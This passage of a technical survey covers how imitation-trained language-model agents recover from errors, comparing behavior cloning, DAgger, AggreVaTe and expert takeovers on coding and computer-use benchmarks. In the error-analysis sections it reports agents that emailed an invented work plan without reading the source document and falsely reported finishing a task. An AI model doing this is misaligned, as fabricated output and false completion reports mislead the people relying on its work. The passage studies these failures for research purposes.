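OpenCUA-72B is probably the nearest case to a clone. The project behind it also released AgentNet, about 22,600 recordings of people using computers, so the model probably learned largely from demonstrations. The recordings keep the people's mistakes and add a written reflection to each step. OpenCUA-72B noticed between 14.1% and 26.1% of its errors, much like stronger agents. It completed 0.9% of the tasks when it took over right after the error and none at greater depths. But it completed only 5.1% of the shorter tasks from a clean start, so its low scores may reflect weak general ability more than a particular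 difficulty recovering. To separate the two, researchers would have to let it continue from equivalent states without the error.

### Do errors get harder to repair with time?

The results show no steady decline in performance as agents take over later in a task, although errors that spread through the task should cause one. Between 0 and 20 turns, completion rose for GPT 5.5 and Kimi-K3 but fell for EvoCUA-32B.

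The completion rate fell between 20 and 25 turns for all four agents that had completed anything at 20. Each agent could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so by turn 25 the screenshot showing the root cause was no longer visible. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed errors more often at 25 turns than at 20. Hu and colleagues suggest that as an error spreads, its symptoms become easier to see but its cause becomes harder to find.

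This explanation is plausible, but the samples are small. GPT 5.5 failed so rarely that all six depths together contain only 69 of its states. Claude Opus 4.8's 7.7% at a depth of 20 turns would match one success in 13 states, so its fall to zero could be the loss of a single success. The set of failures also changes with depth, because a late takeover is possible only if the run lasted long enough and the error was still hidden.

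Errors often stayed hidden for many turns. The first explicit evidence of the root cause appeared a median of 17 turns after it occurred, and in 60% of the failures with such evidence, the evidence appeared only at the final turn. In one run, Kimi-K3 failed to open a user's order history at turn 3 and kept building on that mistake. The error surfaced only at turn 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

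Agents sometimes fail to recover even when the evidence of an error is clear. EvoCUA-32B once tried to type a command into a terminal, but the text never arrived. The screen showed an empty prompt, yet the agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it ran out of turns.

### Errors that no later action can undo

In another of these tasks, GPT 5.5 had to summarize a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document and emailed an invented work plan, list of collaborators and deadline. EvoCUA-32B had to order a trophy for each of ten award categories, but it counted nine and placed the order.

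At first, the agent could easily have fixed either mistake by rewriting the draft or changing a number in the order form. Once it had sent the email or placed the order, it could send a correction or order another trophy, but it could not undo either action. By the measure $u$ from the recovery theorem, writing the false summary did little harm because an expert taking over at that point could still have deleted it, but sending it could make the whole task fail.

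An agent's recovery rate depends partly on whether its environment still allows recovery. Hu and colleagues required the task to be solvable just before the root cause, but it may no longer have been solvable at the takeover, so even a perfect agent might score below 100% on their test.

Coding agents can usually recover from errors more easily, because they can restore a file they have damaged. The action they cannot undo is the last one, submitting the patch.

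### Who decides what counts as an error

The difference between an error and a reasonable attempt is not obvious. Li and Cai instructed their judge to ignore sensible exploration that failed. By that standard, a coding agent that opens linter.py on a reasonable guess has not made an error, but one that keeps rereading the file without learning anything new probably has.

The studies also differ in how much they relied on people. For ReInBench, two language models marked errors independently, and three researchers then checked every mark. If the models' marks differed, the researchers reviewed the whole trajectory again together. Li and Cai relied on a single model and averaged its verdicts over three evaluations. In CUA-Recovery, people labeled the errors and a language model judged completion. The model's verdicts matched those of human judges on 75 of 80 tasks. It marked the other five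 as failed when the human judges had passed them, so the completion rates may be slightly too low. This check did not cover the judgments about noticing.

Errors that annotators miss probably inflate measured recovery rates. An agent that repairs a mistake often announces it, which makes the mistake easy to find, but annotators may also miss a mistake that the agent never notices. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors and repairs 100 of them. If annotators find all the repaired errors but only two thirds of the others, they will report a recovery rate of 60% instead of 50%. Correct actions that annotators mark as errors lower the measured rate, because an agent has no reason to repair them.

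### How cloned coding agents fail

Lauffer and colleagues studied how failed runs ended for coding agents that are pure clones. Their results show what happened after errors that went unrepaired, but not how many errors the agents repaired. GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each of the 32-billion-parameter student's failed runs and chose one category. The table gives the full classification, converted into shares of all failed runs. The earlier figures on loops come from the same classification.

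| How the run failed | Student | With 3,000 more expert trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| **Submitted a patch** | **78.7%** | **82.4%** |
| Wrong solution | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Did not follow instructions | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| Syntax error | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Changed the wrong file | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Missed an edge case | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Other | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| **Submitted nothing** | **21.3%** | **17.6%** |
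| Stuck in a loop | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| Errors in using tools | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Ran out of context | 3.7% | 2.8% |

Loops accounted for at least half of the runs that ended without a patch, but only about a tenth of all failed runs. Adding expert demonstrations reduced the share of failures due to loops and ignored instructions, while the share due to wrong solutions grew.

Few of the failed runs ended with a patch to the wrong file, but searching the wrong files may still have caused failures. A student that searched them until it ran out of turns would count as stuck in a loop, and the judge could not see a mistake made more than 20 turns before the end. GPT-5's labels are also uncertain. Lauffer and colleagues cite 87% agreement between automated and human labels, but that figure comes from an earlier study by other researchers.

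About four in five failed runs ended with a submitted patch. In those runs, the clone finished the task without visibly breaking down, but it had missed an error or failed to repair one.

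## How does DAgger correct the drift, and what changes for language-model agents?

Behavior cloning gives the student no examples of what to do after its own mistakes. DAgger (dataset aggregation) provides them by letting the student act and asking the expert what to do in each state the student reaches. Ross and colleagues proposed the method and proved that, when mistakes are easy to repair, its error grows linearly instead of quadratically.

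### The algorithm

DAgger begins with ordinary cloning and then repeats a loop.

1. Collect expert trajectories and train a first student on them.
2. Run new tasks with a mixture of the two policies. At each turn of round $i$, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the student acts otherwise.
3. In every state that comes up, record the action the expert would take, whoever actually acts.
4. Add these pairs of state and expert action to the data from all earlier rounds.
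5. Train a new student on the combined data.
6. Lower $\beta$ and return to step 2. After $N$ rounds, keep the student that does best on validation tasks.

The policy that visits the states in round $i$ is therefore

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi_e + (1-\beta_i)\,\pi_{\theta_i}$$

The labels always come from the expert. Only the states change, from the expert's toward the student's.

In the simplest schedule, $\beta$ is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. A slower decline can help because early students perform poorly and waste their runs in states a better student would never visit.

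Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a simple controller learned to steer by imitating a person driving on a track floating in space. Training on more laps of human driving did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed a recovery. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labeled images per round, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

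In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of what to do when standing right against one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. DAgger students also got stuck at first, but the expert labeled those states with the actions it would take, and later students learned to get free. A coding agent that keeps rereading the same file is in a similar position to the stuck Mario.

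In the game, halving $\beta$ every round took Mario an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 long, compared with 2,980 for the simplest schedule. Ross and colleagues suggest that this small difference arose because occasional expert actions freed Mario when he was stuck, so the data contained fewer copies of the same stuck state. Lowering $\beta$ by only a tenth per round made learning much slower.

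### Why the error grows linearly

The proof builds on the earlier $uT\varepsilon$ bound, where $u$ is the cost of repairing a single wrong action. Let $J_t$ be the expected total cost when the student does the first $t$ turns of a task and the expert does the rest, so $J_0$ is the expert's cost and $J_T$ is the student's.

Moving from $J_{t-1}$ to $J_t$ changes only who acts at turn $t$. The student does everything before that turn in both cases, and the expert does everything after it. If the two would choose the same action, the cost stays the same. If they disagree, which happens with probability $\varepsilon_t$, the cost rises by at most $u$. Adding up the turns gives

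$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_e) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(J_t - J_{t-1}) \le u\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = uT\varepsilon$$

With 50 turns, an error rate of 0.02 and three turns to repair each error, the student wastes at most three turns more than the expert, while the quadratic bound would allow 50. The repair time $u$ depends on the environment and on the expert's ability to recover, so more labels don't change it.

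The error rate $\varepsilon$ here applies to the states the student itself visits, which change whenever training changes the student. Labels from the third student's runs may not cover the states the fourth student visits. Ross and colleagues therefore treat the rounds as a problem in online learning, where a learner must commit to a policy before seeing the states it will be evaluated on.

Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average loss of policy $\pi$ in the states of round $i$. The learner's regret is the difference between its own average loss over the rounds and that of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight. A learning method is "no-regret" if this difference shrinks toward zero:

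$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_{\theta_i}) - \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) \le \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

Retraining on all the data so far has this property for suitable losses. The rough reason is that each new round is a smaller share of the data, one twentieth by round 20, so the student and the states it visits change little from one round to the next.

If the student does all the acting, $\ell_i(\pi_{\theta_i})$ is its loss in its own states. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the loss of the best policy in hindsight. The students' average loss in their own states is then at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, and at least one of them does no worse than the average. For that student,

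$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + uT(\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N)$$

The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$ before the regret term becomes negligible.

This guarantee has conditions that language-model training rarely meets. The average of $\beta$ over the rounds must go to zero, because otherwise the states come from the mixture rather than from the student alone. For a 50-turn task, the proof no longer limits how much the two sets of states can differ once $\beta$ reaches 0.02. The loss must also be strongly convex, but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. And $\varepsilon_N$ must be small, which it won't be if the student is too weak to copy the expert in the states it reaches.

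Fully retraining a language model on an ever larger dataset takes a lot of compute, but the theory does not require it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that any no-regret method works, including gradient descent on each new batch.

### Counting the cost of a mistake

DAgger gives every disagreement with the expert equal weight. Ross and Bagnell (2014) illustrate the danger in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* with a car near the edge of a cliff. A student that drives straight over the edge disagrees with the expert once. After that, the expert would also go straight, so the student is easy to train to full agreement. Similarly, a coding agent that submits a half-finished patch at turn 6 would disagree only once, while an agent that keeps working and fixes the bug may disagree many times.

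Their alternative, AggreVaTe, measures the cost that follows an action. The student acts until a randomly chosen turn and takes one exploratory action, and then the expert finishes the task. The training example records the total cost from that action onward, called the cost-to-go. The student learns to choose the actions with the lowest cost-to-go, and with enough rounds of a no-regret method, its extra cost over the expert is at most $T\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost-to-go of the actions chosen by the best available student. The factor $u$ drops out because the recorded costs already include the cost of recovering from mistakes.

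This information takes a lot of work to collect. The expert has to complete a whole task to produce one number about one action, whereas DAgger gets a label for every turn of a run. Trying actions at random is also impractical when an action is a passage of text.

Ross and Bagnell describe another weakness, which matters for small students. Suppose a short road along a cliff and a long, safe road lead to the same destination. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so the expert's cost-to-go there is low, and the student learns to take that road even if the student will certainly fall off. Similarly, a small coding agent might learn to begin an ambitious rewrite that only a larger model could finish.

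### What changes for a language model

In the kart game, the state was one image, and the expert labeled it with one steering value. For a language-model agent, the state is the whole history, including everything the student wrote about its own plans. The expert has to read that history, work out what has gone wrong, and write a full turn with reasoning and a tool call.

The reasoning makes the label more informative because it can explain why the student should leave the current file. But the expert may also be unfamiliar with the states the student reaches. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, had a student begin some runs and an expert finish them. Near the handover, the expert more often lacked a clearly preferred next token. This suggests that the expert's labels may be less reliable in the student's states than in its own, although an expert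 with low confidence can still be right.

Labels are also expensive, since the expert has to write a turn even when the student's action is the one executed. Most of the expense can come from the input tokens the expert reads. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that, at typical prices for commercial models, an output token costs four to five times as much as an input token, and an input token cached from a previous call costs about a tenth as much as an uncached one.

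Suppose the history has 30,000 tokens and the label has 300. Measured in input tokens, and with output at five times the price, an isolated label costs

$$30{,}000 + 5 \times 300 = 31{,}500$$

If the run continues with 1,300 new tokens, the label for the next turn costs only $3{,}000 + 1{,}300 + 1{,}500 = 5{,}800$. Labeling consecutive turns of one run is therefore much cheaper than labeling the same number of turns spread across many runs.

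*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, a study from Stanford and New York University, tested how many consecutive expert turns are worth their cost. A student model with 8 billion weights attempted command-line tasks, and the expert took over at one random point in each run. Letting the expert continue for three turns instead of one raised its total cost by 11.0%, and the student trained on the resulting data scored 7.8 points higher on 70 test tasks (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 15.0).

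With a single expert turn per run, the student did no better than the clone it started from. This is weak evidence against DAgger, which labels every turn of a run and so collects far more labels from the same rollouts, but it suggests that an isolated next action may be too little to teach the student to repair a mistake. The three-turn version also beat the best student trained only on full demonstrations, by 5.4 points (0.4 to 10.4), at 83% lower expert cost.

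Unit tests also can't check an expert label that is never executed. If the student acts at turn 7, the tests at the end of the run measure the effects of the student's action, not the quality of the expert's suggestion. Rejection sampling based on those tests can therefore discard good labels from failed runs and keep bad ones from successful runs.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, doubt that DAgger carries over directly to language-model agents. In their method, the expert reads a failed run, finds the earliest error and replaces only that turn. The student then continues from the corrected turn, and the expert can make up to five corrections per task. A correct final answer is indirect evidence that the corrections were sound, so the labels can be tested, but only if the expert can find the earliest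 error.

It is unclear how much the missing check matters. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, the expert did carry out its suggestions, and keeping only the successful continuations made no clear difference to the student's accuracy. Accuracy changed by −0.25 points on a question-answering benchmark and +1.2 points on simulated household chores, and both confidence intervals included zero.

Training also needs a different layout. Cloning can train on a whole transcript in one pass, but a DAgger transcript lacks some of the labels. After turn 7, the history contains what the student did, not the expert's label, which was never executed. The label is a side branch from the history up to turn 7, and no later turns follow it.

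If a run has 50 turns of 1,000 tokens each, cloning processes 50,000 tokens. Processing 50 branches separately, each with its own copy of the history, takes

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 1{,}275{,}000$$

tokens, about 25 times as many. Developers can avoid most of this by storing the history once and using an attention mask, which controls the tokens the model can see, to hide each branch from the turns that follow it.

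### One round on the yamllint bug

The clone opens linter.py at turn 6 although the bug is in config.py. In a DAgger round with $\beta = 0.5$, a coin toss decides whether the expert or the clone acts at each turn, and part of the run might look like this.

| Turn | Who acts | Action carried out | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Student | Open linter.py | Open config.py |
| 7 | Student | Edit linter.py | Leave linter.py alone and open config.py |
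| 8 | Expert | Undo the edit and open config.py | Same as the action |
| 9 | Student | Change config.py to accept a list | The same change, with different reasoning |

All four labels go into the dataset. The label at turn 6 could make the student less likely to open the wrong file, which would lower $q$, the rate at which it leaves the course in the two-state chain. The labels at turns 7 and 8 raise the return rate $r$, because they show the student what to do after opening the wrong file and after making a bad edit.

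After retraining, the student may still open linter.py, but its training data now includes an example of leaving that file. If it opens the wrong file and then the right one in the next round, it reaches turn 8 with a new history, and the expert labels that state too. Each round can add examples from slightly later in the recovery.

DAgger's correction depends on the expert noticing the student's mistake. If the expert just continues the student's search through the wrong files, DAgger will train the student to keep searching them.

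### DAgger on software engineering tasks

Li and colleagues used DAgger to train two Qwen3 coding agents, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on labels from a 30-billion-parameter expert. The training tasks were 2,338 real GitHub issues from the SWE-Gym collection. In each of five rounds, they ran 512 tasks, had the expert label every turn, and trained the agent on the labeled turns. They made three passes over each round's new data, apparently without mixing in data from earlier rounds.

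They mixed expert and student actions in two ways. In the turn-level version, $\beta$ was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the remaining three. In the version modeled on AggreVaTe, the student acted alone for up to 40 turns and the expert finished the run, with longer student openings becoming more common in later rounds. This version switches from student to expert partway through a run, as AggreVaTe does, but it leaves out AggreVaTe's exploratory actions and record of costs, and the student still only learns to copy expert actions.

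The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on 100 SWE-Gym tasks kept out of training and on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On-policy distillation, an alternative method, trains the student on its own runs to match the expert's token probabilities. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for patches that pass the tests.

| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
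|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Cloning with rejection sampling | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Student opening, expert finish | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| DAgger with turn-level mixing | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

DAgger had the best score in every column, but plain cloning provides most of the improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, it accounts for 11.7 of the 16.1 points that the 4B model gained in total and 15.7 of the 22.1 points that the 8B model gained. (The GRPO scores are not a fair comparison, because that training used only 293 tasks.)

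Cloning and DAgger also seem to help in different ways. The untrained 4B model submitted a patch on only 52.1% of tasks and the clone on 97.6%, but the untrained model's patches were correct 21% of the time and the clone's 23%. Much of what the clone learned was therefore to finish and submit, although the untrained model may have submitted mainly on easier tasks. The DAgger-trained model submitted at almost the same rate as the clone, and 28% of its patches were correct.

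Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the failures. It classified about 83 of the 4B clone's failed patches as changing the wrong file, the kind of mistake in the yamllint example, compared with 65 for DAgger and 53 for the version in which the expert finishes after a long student opening. But that last version also submitted more wrong solutions in the right place, about 225 compared with the clone's 194, so finding the right file did not always lead to a fix.

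In the same classification, loops account for a smaller share of the runs that ended without a patch for DAgger than for cloning. Each model had only about ten such runs, so the comparison means little.

### How certain is the gain?

The 3.9-point lead of DAgger over distillation at 4B amounts to 18 more solved tasks out of 466. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is

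$$\sqrt{\frac{0.273 \times 0.727 + 0.234 \times 0.766}{466}} \approx 0.028$$

The lead is then about 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance. At 8B, the lead is 3.6 points, or 1.2 standard errors. DAgger's lead over cloning is somewhat better supported, at 1.6 standard errors for the smaller student and 2.2 for the larger.

The two agents faced the same tasks, however, so a paired comparison could be more precise. Its precision would depend on how many tasks only one agent solved. If DAgger alone solved 40 tasks and distillation alone solved 22, the difference would be $18/\sqrt{62}$, or 2.3 standard errors. If those counts were 80 and 62, the difference would still be 18 tasks, but only 1.5 standard errors.

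Scores also vary between training runs. Hou and colleagues trained the same 8B student with the same expert, using three random seeds for each method, and each method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0 points. If training was about as stable in Li and colleagues' experiments, luck in a single run is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly four points. It is less certain that the gain would carry over to a new set of tasks.

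In Hou and colleagues' setup, the expert solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified, well above Li and colleagues' best student. Hou and colleagues' clone of the expert scored 17.6%, compared with 23.4% for Li and colleagues' clone. Differences in setup, such as the context limit and the number of turns allowed, can evidently matter more than the choice between DAgger and distillation.

### How much of the student's own behavior did it practice on?

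In theory, DAgger's advantage comes from training the student on states it reaches itself, but Li and colleagues' students rarely acted alone for long. Even in the last three rounds, the expert took 60% of the turns. The student averaged 1.7 turns in a row before the expert took over, and the chance that it would take five in a row from any given turn was $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The student that spent its first 29 turns paging through yamllint's files would almost certainly not have done so in these rounds, because the chance of 29 student turns in a row is about 3 in a trillion.

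Li and colleagues kept the expert's share high because weak students soon get into unproductive states, as Mario did. But the experiment does not test the linear bound, because an average $\beta$ of 0.72 is far from the zero that the theorem requires, and five rounds are few for tasks of up to 100 turns. The students mostly practiced responding to one or two of their own turns within a run that the expert kept on track.

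The version with long student openings came closer to the student's own states but scored 2.5 to 2.8 points lower. This difference is at most about one standard error, so it could be noise. It could also mean that an expert's advice is less useful late in a failing run than soon after a mistake.

The amount of data is another possible explanation for DAgger's lead. The cloned model learned from 684 trajectories that passed the tests. DAgger started from 2,560 runs and dropped only those without a valid patch, so it probably kept far more. Li and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples. At the largest number, DAgger solved 26% of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, while cloning solved 19%, down from a peak of 20%. However, the seven-task gap is again only 1.2 standard errors, and the two methods still filtered their data differently.

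A robotics experiment more cleanly isolates the effect of which states are labeled. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot had to retrieve objects from a dense pile. A clone trained on 26,373 labels from expert-controlled runs succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes. Training on the same number of labels from states that a student had visited raised the success rate to 87.8%. With 111,555 labels, the clone reached only 78.8%, while DAgger reached 90.7%. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round.

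For language-model agents, the effect looks smaller. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) compared students trained on equal numbers of expert actions, which continued either the expert's histories or the student's. The expert was the student model with added written guidance. The comparison covered three models in four environments: questions that need tools, office work, household chores and online shopping. Training on student histories gave the higher success rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average gain was 2.1 points.

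An earlier error was still uncorrected in 83% to 85% of the student histories, compared with 14% to 19% of the expert histories. When Gao and colleagues restarted trained agents from histories containing an error, the agent that had practiced on student histories was the best at correcting the error and completing the task.

The gain may be smaller partly because the expert's histories contained some errors, so even the ordinary clone saw some recoveries. The tasks were also short, ending after 15 actions in three of the environments and 32 in the fourth, so an agent that drifted had little time to compound its mistakes.

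## Can the expert take over midway instead of labelling every turn?

Unit tests can't check a DAgger label if the action it recommends is never carried out. Lauffer and colleagues avoid this problem by having the student start the task and the expert finish it, then training the student on the expert's part. They call such a run an on-policy expert correction, which is a form of expert takeover.

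### From switch turn to training data

The procedure for one run is as follows.

1. Draw a switch turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work until that turn. If it submits a patch earlier, discard the run.
3. Rewrite the history in the expert's format, including the system message and past tool calls. Nothing tells the expert that another model took the earlier turns.
4. Let the expert work until it submits a patch or runs out of turns.
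5. Keep the run only if the patch passes every unit test and the run survives the filter for repeated actions and file reads.
6. Mask the student's own turns and train it on the expert's.

The student acts for an average of 15 turns before the expert takes over, counting runs that are later discarded. This is far longer than the student's stretches under Li and colleagues' turn-level mixing.

In the yamllint run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over after the student had searched for 29 turns without success. It found two places in config.py that handled the "ignore" setting, wrote a script that reproduced the error, then changed both. The script still showed one file that yamllint should have ignored. Claude found that the script was passing a full path where the pattern needed a relative one, and corrected the script. After about 30 turns of its own, Claude ran the project's test suite, which passed.

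Claude's turns show how to diagnose a bug, test a fix and recover from a misleading script. But in its first two turns, Claude kept paging through config.py as the student had, so this run probably does little to discourage the habit that wasted the opening turns.

### What a takeover gains and loses

The main advantage over DAgger is that the expert finishes the run, so unit tests can check the result. Training is also simpler, because one pass over the transcript covers all the expert's turns. Lauffer adds in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that the expert has to process the whole history from scratch only once, at the switch. The method also works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

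Lauffer and colleagues say that DAgger's no-regret guarantee is not known to hold when the expert takes over midway. Only the expert's first turn responds to a history that the student produced alone. After that, the expert's own actions make up a growing share of the history. The student's opening turns also go out of date as training changes the student. As a remedy, they suggest several rounds with fresh openings.

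Takeovers also rarely correct a mistake at the turn where it happens. If the student opens linter.py at turn 6, DAgger records which file the expert would have opened instead. A takeover does this only if the switch falls on that very turn, a chance of about 1 in 31. In the two-state chain, takeovers should therefore mainly raise the return rate $r$ and do less to lower $q$, the rate of leaving the course. (Li and colleagues' version with long student openings doesn't have this gap, because their expert labels the student's turns too.)

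When the switch turn is drawn evenly from 0 to 30, the expert is already in control at turn 5 in only about a fifth of runs, so takeovers provide few expert examples of how to begin a task. Full expert demonstrations supply those examples, which may explain why Lauffer and colleagues got better results from mixing the two than from either alone.

The expert also has to work from whatever state the student leaves. Lauffer and colleagues chose training tasks that Claude had solved before. When Claude took over from the student partway through, 62.3% of runs ended in a correct patch, compared with 36% when the student worked alone. Some of Claude's failures would have happened anyway, since a model that solved a task once may fail the next time. Running Claude again from the beginning on the same tasks would show how much the student's earlier turns lowered its success rate.

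### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 2,000 of Claude's trajectories. Training it on 3,000 more of these demonstrations raised the score to 36.0%. Training it instead on 2,000 more demonstrations and 961 takeovers raised the score to 40.0%.

The table compares these and other versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. The last column divides each difference by its standard error, treating the two scores as independent samples of 500 tasks. A value below about 2 is too small to rule out chance.

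| Comparison | Scores | Difference in solved tasks | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before and after training on the best mixture | 31.2% and 40.0% | 44 | 2.9 |
| Student before and after 3,000 more demonstrations | 31.2% and 36.0% | 24 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 demonstrations and the best mixture | 36.0% and 40.0% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 demonstrations and an even mixture of 1,922 runs | 34.4% and 39.0% | 23 | 1.5 |
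| Best mixture without and with masking | 31.8% and 40.0% | 41 | 2.7 |
| Best mixture without and with the repetition filter | 36.4% and 40.0% | 18 | 1.2 |
| Early and late switches | 31.0% and 32.6% | 8 | 0.5 |

Only the total gain and the effect of masking are clearly larger than sampling noise. The advantage of takeovers over extra demonstrations is not, although a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. Lauffer and colleagues also tried several mixtures on the same benchmark, and the best of several scores tends to be partly luck.

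Some evidence suggests that the 36.0% is at least a fair baseline. Lauffer and colleagues re-ran the published model, which had trained on 5,016 of Claude's trajectories in one go, and it scored 36.4%. But its developers had reported a score slightly above 40.0%, so the takeover model is an advance only within this study.

The smaller student, with 7 billion parameters, learned from a weaker expert, an open 32-billion-parameter model that was itself a clone of Claude. Its score rose from 13.3% to 17% on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a gain of 1.3 standard errors, and it reached 20.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Lauffer and colleagues report relative improvements over cloning on SWE-bench Verified of 14% for the small model and 13% for the large one, whose score rose from 34.4% to 39.0% in the table.

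Takeovers also did better in independent tests, but the effect was small. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, they beat the best clone by 0.5 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.9), and by 1.1 points on the household chores, where the interval included zero.

GPT-5's classification of failed runs gives no sign that the agent got stuck less often after training on takeovers, as it should have if takeovers teach recovery. Converted into numbers of tasks, the results are about 28 loops without a patch for the model trained on 3,000 demonstrations and 29 for the best takeover mixture. The takeover model had 20 fewer failures overall, mostly because it submitted fewer wrong solutions (about 147 instead of 157) and changed the wrong file less often (7 instead of 13). These counts are small and depend on GPT-5's judgment, but they suggest that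 the takeovers helped the agent find and fix bugs rather than escape from loops.

### Masking and filtering

Without masking, the student trains on its own turns as well as the expert's. The 32-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its gain when trained this way, and failures to follow instructions more than doubled, from about 59 tasks to 132. In the yamllint run, an unmasked loss would train the student on 29 turns of aimless reading as if they had led to the fix. Masking made no difference for the smaller model, which scored 17% on SWE-bench Lite either way.

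The repetition filter had its clearest effect on the smaller model. Without it, the score fell from 17% to 11%, a drop of 2.1 standard errors that left the model below its starting point. The filter removed 260 runs in that experiment, 167 for repeated file reading and 93 for identical actions. In the experiment with the larger model, it removed only 45, 43 of them for repeated file reading.

Masking already removes the student's repetition from the loss, so it is not obvious why the filter matters. One explanation is that the expert sometimes continues the student's loop, as Claude briefly did with config.py, and the expert's turns do count toward the loss. This would fit the filter's larger effect on the smaller model, whose expert was itself an open model. Lauffer and colleagues describe open models as prone to loops.

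The filter may also remove useful data. The yamllint student read files on more than 20 consecutive turns, so the rule as stated would exclude the run that Lauffer and colleagues use to illustrate their training data. A run in which the expert breaks a long loop is a good demonstration of recovery. A better rule might count only repetitions by the expert.

### Why the student's own successes made it worse

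Lauffer and colleagues also trained each student on runs it had completed alone, keeping only those that passed the tests and the repetition filter. The smaller student improved little, if at all, and the larger one got much worse.

This is surprising, because selecting for success should favor good habits. Suppose a student rereads files needlessly in half its runs, and succeeds in 30% of those and 42% of the others. Its overall success rate is then 36%, and the share of successful runs that contain the bad habit is

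$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.36} \approx 42\%$$

A student that copied these runs perfectly would reread files less often than before. The cards example from Douglas and colleagues, in which a model improves by training on its own wins, relies on the same effect.

Lauffer and colleagues blame bad habits that remain in runs that pass the tests. In the example, 42% of the successful runs still show the habit, and training makes those runs more probable too. But this can only explain why the improvement is small, since the habit was more common before. For the student to get worse, training must also have distorted its behavior in some other way. They suggest that in repetitive runs, the many near-identical actions dominate the gradient and the model overfits to them. The filter may have missed milder cases of repetition.

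The choice of tasks may have contributed. The student attempted each task three times, so tasks that were easy for it could appear up to three times in the data, and Lauffer and colleagues had found that too many runs of the same task hurt performance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training on the student's turns was also harmful in the experiment without masking, where the takeovers came from a single pass over the tasks. Training on one success per task, with harder tasks weighted more heavily, would show how much the repeats matter.

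### When to switch, and for how long

To test how the timing of the switch affects training, Lauffer and colleagues made three training sets, each with 372 takeovers and 372 demonstrations. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 31.0% when trained with switches at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% with switches at turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% with switches at turns 16 to 30. They conclude that later switches help more, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight tasks. None of the three scores is much above the untrained student's 31.2%, so the experiment may have been too small to reveal an effect.

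The sets also differ in more than timing. A late switch is possible only if the student has not yet submitted a patch, which probably selects harder tasks, and it leaves fewer expert turns to learn from. Drawing the switch turn from a fixed range similarly skews the whole dataset toward long runs. A student run that would end after 12 turns is kept only if the switch falls within those turns, which happens about 39% of the time. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* avoids this by running the student to the end first and then picking a switch turn from the turns it took.

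Lauffer suggests another option, which is to switch to the expert when the student goes off track. This would use the expert's time where it is most needed, but something has to detect the mistake. The Stanford and New York University study tested a version in which the expert continued only the runs the student had failed, which cut the expert's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on household chores. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on HotpotQA and by 1.4 on the chores, where the difference was within the margin of error.

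The expert may not have to finish the run either. On the command-line tasks, stopping it after three turns cost 22% less than letting it finish, and accuracy was 0.6 points lower, with a confidence interval from −6.2 to 5.0. Three turns were too few on household chores, where accuracy was 3.8 points lower than with full takeovers. Five turns reduced the gap to 1.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

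A compromise is to let the expert finish the run, check the result, and train only on the expert's first few turns. On HotpotQA, when the expert continued only failed runs, dropping everything after its third turn removed 1.6% of the training text and raised accuracy by 0.3 points. The study suggests that continuations run long when the expert is struggling, so their last turns are poor examples.

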